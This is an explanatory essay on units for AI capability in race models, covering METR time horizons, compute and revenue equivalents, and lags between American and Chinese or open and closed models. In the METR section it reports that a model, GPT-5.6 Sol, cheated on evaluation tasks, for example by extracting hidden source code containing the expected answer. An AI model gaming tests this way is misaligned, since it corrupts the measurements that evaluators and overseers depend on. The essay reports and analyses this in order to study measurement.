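A point on an index or a rating has meaning only within the system that produces it. Some researchers therefore express AI capability in units already used for other things, such as minutes of human work, computing operations or dollars. These units all have a true zero, so one amount can be twice another. Before using them in a race equation, a researcher has to check whether twice the amount also means twice the capability.

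### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person about 3 seconds. Writing a script to convert data files takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

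Skilled professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its results:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, σ is the logistic curve and β is the slope. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the AI model succeeds half the time. The formula resembles the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but a task's difficulty is set by how long humans take to do it instead of by AI results.

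The horizon at any other success rate follows from h and β:

h_p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For example, an AI model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.86 should succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Both horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3 over that period.

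The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people take to do the tasks, not the time an AI model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, so a model's chance on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

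### What a ratio of two horizons means

Task length is on a ratio scale, but an AI model with an eight-hour horizon is not necessarily twice as capable as one with a four-hour horizon. A horizon of zero also does not imply zero capability, because an AI model that failed even the shortest software tasks might still translate well or play good chess.

The ratio between two AI models' time horizons can depend on the success rate. Suppose A has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6, while B has a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 1. At 80% success, A's horizon is 12 minutes and B's is 22.5, so B now has the longer horizon. If both had the same slope, the ratio would be the same at every success rate. In a comparison of fitting methods, METR (2026) found that using a single slope for all AI models gave the best predictions for tasks left out of the fit, so a race model should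 probably use horizons estimated that way.

Task length also depends on whose time is measured. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own programming jobs, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If contractors always took ten times as long, switching groups would change only the unit, and ratios between AI models would stay the same. Because the factor varies between tasks, the choice of group can change the ratios too.

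Horizons vary widely with the kind of work. METR (2026), in a note by one of the method's main authors on its limitations, reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks. The note puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about two minutes.

Equal ratios between time horizons may not represent equal progress, even within software. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI is a linear function of the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate the shape of the function from the data, requiring only that difficulty never fall as human time rises. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase in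 horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Their two models predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 measures they tried, although some margins of error were wide. They also estimated each AI model's ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these ability estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own revised horizons did. METR's curve may therefore be a good index of software ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading. A researcher who needs equal steps could use the ability estimates directly, but would lose the outside unit.

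### The current series and its limits

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the 50% horizons of 14 AI models. The table shows some of these horizons in minutes.

| AI model | Original suite | Expanded suite | 95% interval, expanded suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 58–170 |
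| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

Estimated task lengths mostly fell for older AI models and rose for newer ones, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. In a race model that used this estimate, the growth rate would have risen by about a quarter, mainly because of the choice of tasks.

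Long tasks are the main weakness. The expanded suite has 31 tasks that should take a person at least eight hours, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than labeled, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

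*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a cheaper way to extend the scale. It estimates a task's difficulty from AI results, then uses known human times to convert that difficulty into a predicted human time, so researchers don't have to time people on each new task. This would help with new benchmarks, but Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between time and difficulty may change again on longer tasks. Researchers could not detect such a change from the predicted times, which are calculated on the assumption that the relation continues.

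An AI model's 50% horizon also depends on how METR fits the curve and which tasks it includes. In March 2026 METR removed a penalty that had made the curves too shallow, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 then had a horizon of almost 12 hours, or just over seven using only the private tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to nine hours. This happens because the logistic curve treats failures on very easy tasks as extremely unlikely, so even a few failures flatten the curve and move the 50% point to longer tasks. Since better results can lower an AI model's horizon, the measure isn't fully reliable even for ranking.

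How cheating is scored can change a horizon estimate far more than the choice of curve. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public AI model it had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. If METR counts cheating as failure, Sol's 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving out those attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Its tracker had carried a warning since May that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

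METR released a broader evaluation in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, which its full title describes as getting harder to measure. The new evaluation includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continue to improve exponentially, but AI models do worse where success requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Adding more automatically scored tasks would extend the horizon series without showing this weakness.

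### From index points to minutes

Ho and colleagues connected their capability scale to METR's original horizons. They used about 60% of the AI models that had both measures to fit a line between capability C and the logarithm of the horizon, and kept the rest to check it. The result, in minutes, is

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The line explains 85% of the variance in log horizons. Across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%.

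The horizon doubles when 3.69C rises by ln 2, which requires 0.188 units of C. One unit of C equals about 23.8 ECI points, which gives

0.188 × 23.8 ≈ 4.5 ECI points per doubling

At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months and grow almost ninefold in a year. A steady rise in ECI points therefore corresponds to exponential growth in minutes. On Richardson's plot, the same progress would suggest an unstable race if measured in minutes, but no feedback if measured in index points.

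The formula gives 181 minutes for GPT-5 and 108 for o3, close to the values in the table, but 37 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 43 for Claude Opus 4, well below METR's estimates. This fits the earlier finding that Claude models tend to do better on software than their general index would imply. The formula is therefore more useful for tracking the whole field over several years than for comparing two developers. The fit is also close partly because both measures have risen over time.

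The uncertainty about Sol, from 11.3 to 270 hours, is equivalent to about 20 ECI points, the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Scoring cheating differently could add or remove more than a year of apparent progress.

### Whether human time is a good unit

One objection to using minutes as a measure of capability is that human time itself may grow exponentially with difficulty. Suppose that a person of ability H needs

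t = exp(D − H)

minutes for a task of difficulty D. If an AI model can handle tasks that are one unit more difficult each year, its horizon will grow by a factor of 2.72 a year. The exponential growth then comes from how people slow down on harder tasks, while the AI model's own progress on the difficulty scale is steady.

Some evidence supports this way of thinking. METR finds that differences between people's times on the same task fit a multiplicative pattern reasonably well, and the gap between maintainers and contractors was also a large multiple. A native speaker might read a page of Portuguese in two minutes and a beginner with a dictionary in two hours, but few people would conclude that the native speaker is 60 times as good at Portuguese.

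Assuming that capability is proportional to the horizon in minutes also makes recent releases look implausibly important. In the table, o3's horizon is 61 minutes longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute horizon, so the step from Sonnet to o3 would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Sonnet.

Someone who defends measuring tasks in minutes can reply that employers pay for labour by time. If the purpose is to measure how much human work AI can replace, a two-hour task counts twice as much as a one-hour task, regardless of difficulty. On this view, the exponential growth in task length is real growth in something with economic value.

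The value of a longer horizon depends on how much work there is at each task length. Suppose an industry's wage bill is divided equally among ten groups of tasks, with the tasks in each group twice as long as those in the one before, from one minute to about 17 hours. If an AI model replaces all work up to its horizon, each doubling of the horizon adds a tenth of the wage bill. The value of AI then rises with the logarithm of the horizon, even though the industry pays by the hour. It would rise in proportion to the horizon only if each group accounted for twice the wages of the one before.

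The assumption that AI replaces all work up to its horizon also overstates what AI can automate. METR's January note points out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. It also mentions an OpenAI study of freelance programming jobs in which pay did not correlate with AI success. The logarithm of the horizon therefore looks like a better starting point for capability in a race model, and minutes should enter only through a labour term supported by separate evidence.

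### A forecast built on time horizons

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, extrapolates the time horizon in its forecasting model to estimate when an Automated Coder, an AI able to take over an AI company's coding work, will arrive. The group must assume what horizon such an AI would need, and has considered 80% horizons of roughly 3 to 125 years of human work.

That wide range covers only 5.4 doublings. If the horizon doubled every four months, its two ends would be less than two years apart. One advantage of using the horizon this way is that an error in the level of an exponential series has a limited effect on dates.

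The growth pattern matters much more. A parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor describes how hard each doubling is compared with the last. According to METR's note on limitations, changing it can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and there are few data to determine its value. A simplified version in calendar time shows why. Suppose the next doubling takes four months, and each one after that takes d times as long as the one before. The time needed for ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, is then:

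| Factor d | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26 months |
| 1.0 | 40 months |
| 1.1 | 64 months |

With a factor of 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. An infinite horizon can make sense, because an AI model that could do any task a person can do would have no longest task. But Ho and colleagues' formula gives a finite horizon at every finite capability, so it cannot hold all the way to that point. The horizon may grow without limit as AI approaches general human ability, even if progress continues at an ordinary pace.

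Forecasts of this kind also assume that horizons on test tasks are informative about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that their AI models' horizons on internal company work are much shorter. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's trend imply. If real horizons were always a tenth of test horizons, a forecaster could correct for this by delaying the forecast by about 3.3 doubling times. But no fixed delay will work if real horizons grow more slowly than test horizons, as Naam claims. His evidence on growth covers only a few months, and he uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not released figures of the same quality.

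### Compute equivalents

Another way to give capability an outside unit is to ask how much computing power it would take to produce it. Suppose that

C = k log₁₀ F + b

where F is the number of operations used to train an AI model, k is the gain in capability from ten times as much training, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. With b fixed at its value on some reference date, every capability level corresponds to an amount of computation. The ratio between the amounts for two AI models, 1 and 2, is

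F₂/F₁ = 10^((C₂ − C₁)/k)

Computation has a true zero and an exact unit, and moving the zero of C doesn't change the ratio. But the ratio is extremely sensitive to k, which is hard to estimate. The values of k below are illustrative, and the yearly gain of 0.55 units is Ho and colleagues' estimate.

| Gain from tenfold computation, k | One year's progress is worth |
|---|---|
| 0.25 units | 158 times the computation |
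| 0.5 units | 13 times |
| 1 unit | 3.5 times |

Halving k squares the ratio, so even a modest uncertainty in k produces a wide range of equivalents.

Estimating k is difficult because developers improve their algorithms while they increase computation. Suppose that computation grows tenfold in a year and capability rises by 0.55 units, of which better algorithms contribute 0.3. The true k is then 0.25. A researcher who credits the whole gain to computation will estimate k at 0.55 and conclude that the year's progress was equivalent to a tenfold increase in computation. Without the better algorithms, the same progress would have required a 158-fold increase.

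Comparing AI models of different sizes from the same family helps, because their algorithms are similar. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found their straight-line relation between benchmark components and log compute within such families. However, k may differ between families, or between small and large AI models. The compute equivalents of two rivals with the same index score would then depend on whose algorithms the researcher used as the reference.

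A compute equivalent adds no information about an AI model beyond its index score and the assumed k. It is useful in a race model for questions about resources, such as how much more computing power a follower would need to match the leader with its present methods.

### Revenue as an anchor

Revenue avoids one problem with indices, the need to choose weights, because customers decide for themselves how much programming matters compared with mathematics. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project observed that AI revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The growth rate was therefore ln 10/15, or 0.154 per point, which means revenue doubled about every 4.5 points.

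The time horizon doubles over the same number of points. Revenue has therefore been roughly proportional to the horizon. This is only weak evidence that minutes of labour measure economic value, because any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will appear to follow a power law. Their growth rates could match by coincidence, and neither rate is known precisely.

Revenue also rises for reasons other than capability. Companies need time to adopt new tools, and developers can't sell more than their data centres can supply. Suppose that in one year the index rises by 15 points and revenue grows tenfold, but revenue would have doubled anyway as more customers adopted existing AI models. The extra capability then accounts for a factor of five, and the rate per point falls from 0.154 to 0.107.

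Most race models need a measure of profit, and revenue can rise while profit falls. If a developer's revenue goes from $10 billion to $100 billion and its costs go from $12 billion to $115 billion, its loss grows from $2 billion to $15 billion. Revenue growth is a good guide to profit growth only if the profit margin is positive and fairly stable.

### One scale for Fudenberg and Koh's game

Researchers can use revenue data to check how well an index suits Fudenberg and Koh's game, in which two firms decide whether to race or pace. Their formula needs a scale on which progress at full speed has a constant rate, profit grows exponentially with the score, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leader is above a safety threshold.

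The ECI comes reasonably close to meeting the first two conditions over recent years. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and revenue has grown roughly exponentially with the index. The logarithm of the time horizon does about as well because it is nearly a linear function of the ECI. The time horizon in minutes fails the first condition because its growth keeps speeding up. The ECI's rise of 14 points a year represents full speed only if developers have not been holding back.

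Suppose, for the sake of a calculation, that profit is a fixed share of revenue and that 14 points a year is full speed. When both firms advance together, their profits grow at the rate α − β, where α is the effect of a firm's own capability and β the effect of its rival's. With one year of full-speed progress as the unit,

α − β = 14 × 0.154 ≈ 2.15 per year

This is a problem for the model, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that the discount rate r is greater than α − β. Otherwise, the profits of two firms that raced forever without a disaster would have infinite value. A discount rate of 2.15 would mean that a dollar of profit next year is worth less than 12 cents today, far below what an ordinary company assumes. The recent relation between capability and revenue can't continue indefinitely, so an exponential can describe profit only for a limited period.

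If we accept such a high discount rate anyway, and the safety threshold rises at half of full speed, the lower cutoff is 0.5 × 2.15, or about 1.07 per year. Pacing would be worth more than racing only if the effective hazard exceeded this cutoff, which is about a 66% chance of disaster within a year if the hazard is constant. I would not treat that as an estimate of when real companies would pace, because it mostly reflects the assumption that several-fold profit growth never ends.

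The common trend in revenue also determines only the difference between α and β, while the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, depends on α alone. Comparing the two firms can supply the missing information. In the model, the ratio of their profits is

exp((α + β)(A₁ − A₂))

where A₁ and A₂ are their capabilities. Suppose that a firm with a 3-point lead earns twice as much as its rival. Then α + β is ln 2/3, or 0.231 per point, which is 3.23 per year of full-speed progress. Combined with the difference of 2.15, this gives α ≈ 2.69 and β ≈ 0.54. The upper cutoff is then about 1.35. In practice, the firm with the better AI model may also have a better-known product or more computing capacity, so a simple comparison would probably give the wrong value for α + β.

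The third condition is the hardest to check. Safety research has no ECI score, and there is no record of disasters from which to estimate how risk rises with capability. One possible threshold is the length of the longest task on which evaluators can reliably detect dangerous behaviour, because its logarithm could be measured on the same scale as the logarithm of the time horizon. The difference between the two logarithms would then give the ratio of the lengths. For example, the frontier time horizon might be four times as long as the longest task that evaluators can check. Whether the chance of disaster depends on that ratio would have to be tested separately, because a good fit between capability and revenue is not evidence for it.

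## Measuring the gap between rivals in points, ratios or months

Many race models need a measure of how far apart the rivals are. Richardson discarded a variant of his equations in which each country reacts to this distance, and in Fudenberg and Koh's game the distance affects each firm's profit. For AI, researchers can measure the gap in percentage points, index points, hours of task length or months. The choice of unit can determine whether the race seems to be getting closer.

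### One race on four scales

In the earlier example race, two developers each gain 15 index points a year and the follower is always 5 points behind. Suppose the leader's time horizon is one hour in year 0 and horizons double with every 4.5 index points, as calculated in the previous section.

| Year | Index gap | Score gap | Ratio of horizons | Difference in horizons | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
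| 0 | 5 points | 23.1 percentage points | 2.2 | 0.5 hours | 4 months |
| 1 | 5 points | 7.2 percentage points | 2.2 | 5.4 hours | 4 months |
| 2 | 5 points | 0.4 percentage points | 2.2 | 55 hours | 4 months |

The gap between the rivals holds steady in index points and nearly closes in percentage points, but measured in hours it grows about a hundredfold in two years.

The ratio of horizons stays constant along with the index gap because the assumed relation between the index and the horizon is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The lag also stays constant because the leader's speed does. If both developers moved at 30 points a year and the follower stayed four months behind, the index gap would be 10 points instead of 5.

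### The lag equation

The lag, L, is the time between the leader reaching a capability level and the follower reaching it. If C_F is the follower's capability and C_L the leader's, then

C_F(t) = C_L(t − L)

With a lag of four months, the follower is now where the leader was four months ago. Writing a prime for a rate of change and differentiating both sides gives

C_F′(t) = C_L′(t − L)·(1 − dL/dt)

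and therefore

dL/dt = 1 − C_F′(t)/C_L′(t − L)

The fraction compares the follower's present speed with the leader's speed when it passed the same level. If the speeds are equal, the lag stays constant. If the leader passed a level at 15 points a year and the follower passes it at 20, the lag shrinks by a third of a month each month, so a four-month lag would close in a year if that ratio persisted. If the follower makes no progress, the lag grows by one month each month.

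Rescaling capability with any smooth increasing function does not affect this equation. Both speeds are taken at the same capability level, so the rescaling multiplies them by the same factor, which cancels. An ordinal scale of capability is thus enough to define a lag, but the lag itself is on a ratio scale, because months are equal units and a lag of zero means the rivals are level. Researchers can therefore average lags, subtract them and say that one is twice as long as another.

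Some biases cancel in the same way. If every AI model at a given level gets the same inflated score, the inflation is another relabelling of the scale. In an online dashboard by SPAR (2026), the scores developers publish themselves are on average 5.0 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese developers, which suggests that their inflation is at least roughly equal. A bias that helps only the follower doesn't cancel. In the example race, a follower that gained 2 index points by tuning for the tests would appear 2.4 months behind instead of 4.

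### Reading ages and other order-based gaps

Schools use a similar measure when they give a pupil a reading age. A ten-year-old who reads as well as the average eight-year-old is two years behind, even if the test's designers stretch or squeeze the scale of marks.

Education researchers, including Andrew Ho, who is not the Ho of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) paper, have also developed measures of the gap between groups that use only the order of scores. A basic one is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group outscores a randomly chosen member of the other. In the first section's example, one pair of pupils had marks of 1 and 9, and the other had marks of 4 and 5. Taking square roots changed which pair had the higher average, but a random member of the first pair beats a random member of the second half the time, with or without the square roots.

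Ho and Sean Reardon turn this probability, P, into a gap in standard deviations:

V = √2·Φ⁻¹(P)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. V is the gap that would produce the probability P if both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width. If P is 64%, V is about 0.5.

This works well for thousands of pupils but less well for two AI developers, because each has few AI models and could worsen its result just by releasing several small, cheap ones. A lag avoids this problem because it depends only on the best AI model each rival has at a given time.

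### Published estimates

Most published estimates of the lag compare closed AI models, which users can access only through the developer's service, with open-weight ones, or American models with Chinese ones. The two comparisons overlap because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the overall record-holders on the ECI by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and found the last date on which the overall record-holder was not significantly better. To test significance, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and refitted the index. It treated an open-weight model as having caught up if the model scored higher than the record-holder in at least 5% of these refits.

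This rule favours the follower, because it treats a difference too small to detect as no difference. If the scores were noisy enough, every open-weight model would appear to have caught up. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 index points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, that is about seven months of progress, so the stricter rule fits the index gap better.

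Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025. The increase from three months to four is smaller than the effect of choosing the stricter rule.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It counted scores within one index point as equal. The 14-month lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Both the tie rule and later revisions of the index affect that figure. In the September 2026 edition, the first Chinese model within a point of GPT-4 is Qwen2-72B, from June 2024, and the first with a strictly higher score is Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024. The lag would then be about 15 months with the tie rule or 18 months without it.

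Two government bodies have measured lags with their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models' lag behind the frontier at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier.

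AISI also ran each AI model ten times on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The number of completed steps also doesn't show whether a model got stuck because it lacked a cyber skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

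The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. According to Digital Today, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas and found that the model performed similarly to GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, was six to seven months behind. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

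### Why the estimates differ

The choice of test can almost double an AI model's measured lag. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and four measures match it to different predecessors. For one of these measures, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds the earliest date on which a closed model had an Artificial Analysis score at least as high. The last row of the table applies the same rule to the central estimates in Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

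| Measure | First or comparable closed model | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| ECI | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 months |

These lags may all be correct, because each comes from a different mix of abilities, and a developer can be three months behind on one mix and seven months behind on another. A lag can change when the test measures different abilities, though it stays the same when the scores are only rescaled.

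Lags also become unreliable when the leader is progressing slowly. An error in the follower's score changes the lag by roughly that error divided by the rate at which the leader's score was rising when it passed the same level. At 14 points a year, an error of one point changes the lag by 26 days. But the ECI record rose by only 0.3 points from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 until Gemini 3 Pro came out that November. Two Chinese models released four days apart in April 2026 have scores on either side of this plateau. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.0 and has a lag of 5.0 months, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2, which is 1.8 points lower, and has a lag of 8.5 months, which is 3.5 months longer.

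The second of these figures agrees with CAISI's estimate of about eight months for the same AI model. But AISI found V4 Pro comparable on short cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, which was only five months older. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 have almost identical scores on the ECI, although GPT-5 came out three and a half months earlier. A lag should run from the first model to reach a given level, so measuring from a later model of equal ability makes it too short. But Opus 4.5 may well have been the first to reach this level of cyber ability, in which case the difference between five and eight months reflects the choice of tests.

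The lag also depends on when researchers measure it. Between releases, the follower's public capability doesn't change, so its lag grows by a day each day until it releases a better AI model. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model on the ECI was Qwen3.7-Max, which was 7.1 months behind. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. Epoch AI averages the lag over all days, including those between releases, whereas AISI and CAISI compare release dates. Suppose a leader improves steadily and a follower releases an AI model every six months, each four months behind at launch. The lag then averages four months on release days but seven months over all days.

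The uncertainty in a single score can be just as large. Kimi K3's 90% interval on the ECI runs from 154.7 to 159.7. With the American scores held at their central values, its lag would be 7.1 months at the lower end and 2.8 months at the upper end. This range is rough because errors in the American and Chinese scores are partly shared.

Some evaluations show which model is ahead but not precisely by how many months. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A joint preliminary assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. This is compatible with K3's lag of about four months on a general index, because frontier models can improve a lot in four months.

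### What months leave out

A lag in months doesn't measure how fast the leader is currently improving. If the leader's time horizon doubles every four months, it can handle tasks twice as long as a follower four months behind. If the horizon doubles once a year, the same lag means tasks only 1.26 times as long. A month's lead is therefore worth more in a fast race, and how much more depends on profits or military advantage, which a researcher has to measure separately.

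A lag in months also doesn't indicate whether rivals have reached a dangerous level of capability. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, two firms can be four months apart when both are well below the safety threshold or when both are far above it.

AISI treats the lag as preparation time, the period in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have open-weight ones of similar ability. Defenders need to know how long open-weight models will take to reach the present level of closed models, but a measured lag is the time they took to reach a level that closed models passed some time ago. The two are equal only if the lag stays constant. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

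If the leader in the example race jumps by 10 points and both developers then continue at 15 points a year, the index gap immediately rises from 5 to 15 points. But the measured lag stays at four months for the next four months, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before the jump. The lag then grows by a month each month until it reaches a year. A researcher tracking only the lag would not detect the jump until four months after it happened.

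Release policies distort the lag too. If the leader keeps each AI model private for m_L months and the follower for m_F months, then with a constant true lag

public lag = true lag + m_F − m_L

If the leader waited six months before each release and the follower waited one, a true lag of nine months would look like four from public releases. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low, partly because some closed models are unreleased and partly because open-weight models appear to be tuned more heavily for public benchmarks.

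Two AI models with the same score may cost very different amounts to use. On tasks that both solved every time, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 at the developers' advertised prices. If a race depends on how much work each side can do with a fixed budget, GLM-5.2 may have been ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which it had taken four months to match.

### A race equation for the lag

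A lag doesn't measure the leader's progress, so a race model also needs a variable for the leader, such as its ECI score or the logarithm of its time horizon. If the leader gains a steady v points a year, the follower's index score is the leader's score minus vL, where L is the lag in years. If the leader's speed has varied, the model needs the leader's past scores over the period of the lag.

Researchers can still model the lag without a cardinal measure of capability. Suppose that a follower finds it easier to catch up when it is further behind, because it can copy published methods or learn from the leader's products. A simple equation for this is

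dL/dt = −κ(L − L₀)

where L₀ is the lag at which copying gives no further advantage and κ is the speed of adjustment. If L₀ is four months and κ is 1 per year, a ten-month lag falls to about 6.2 months after a year. At the start, the follower passes through each level 1.5 times as fast as the leader did. Every quantity in this equation is a time or a ratio of speeds at the same level, so no change of the capability scale affects it.

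Real followers may not behave this way. Fitting the equation to daily lags would be misleading, because the lag falls whenever the follower releases a better AI model, and this can look like a return to L₀. It would be better to compare lags at successive releases, but there are few releases and the errors in the lags are often several months, so an estimate of κ would be very uncertain.

### A procedure for modellers

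When a race model needs capability itself and not just a lag, a researcher can take the following steps:

1. Keep capability, C, as an unobserved variable in the race equation. Do not put a benchmark score, rating or time horizon in its place.

2. Write a separate observation equation for each kind of evidence. For AI model i on benchmark j, the score could be

   s_ij = f_j + (c_j − f_j)·σ(α_j(C_i − D_j)) + b_ij + e_ij

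The logistic part is the curve Epoch AI uses for the ECI. The benchmark's floor f_j allows for guessing, its ceiling c_j allows for faulty tasks, b_ij is bias from contamination or tuning, and e_ij is random error. A time horizon needs its own equation, such as one in which its logarithm is a linear function of C.

3. Set limits on b_ij using audits, rewritten questions or private tests. The scores alone cannot separate a bias shared across all of an AI model's benchmarks from real capability.

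4. Fit the race equation and the observation equations together, so that uncertainty about C carries through to the conclusions. Record when each AI model was built, if known, as well as when it came out.

5. Refit the same race equation with C replaced by other increasing functions of C, such as e^C and −e^(−C), and report which conclusions hold each time.

The fifth step matters even for a simple question about the race between the United States and China, such as whether the gap between them has widened. When DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, it was 2.9 index points behind OpenAI's o1. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it was 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5.

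The gap had grown by about three quarters in index points. It had almost quadrupled when measured by the predicted odds of success on WinoGrande, but had shrunk by a fifth when measured by the odds of failure.

On all three scales, the lag at release was 1.1 months for DeepSeek-R1 and 4.4 months for Kimi K3. Even the low end of the 90% interval for K3's lag was 2.8 months. According to these scores, China's best new AI model was further behind in time in July 2026 than in January 2025, although both lags compare only public releases.
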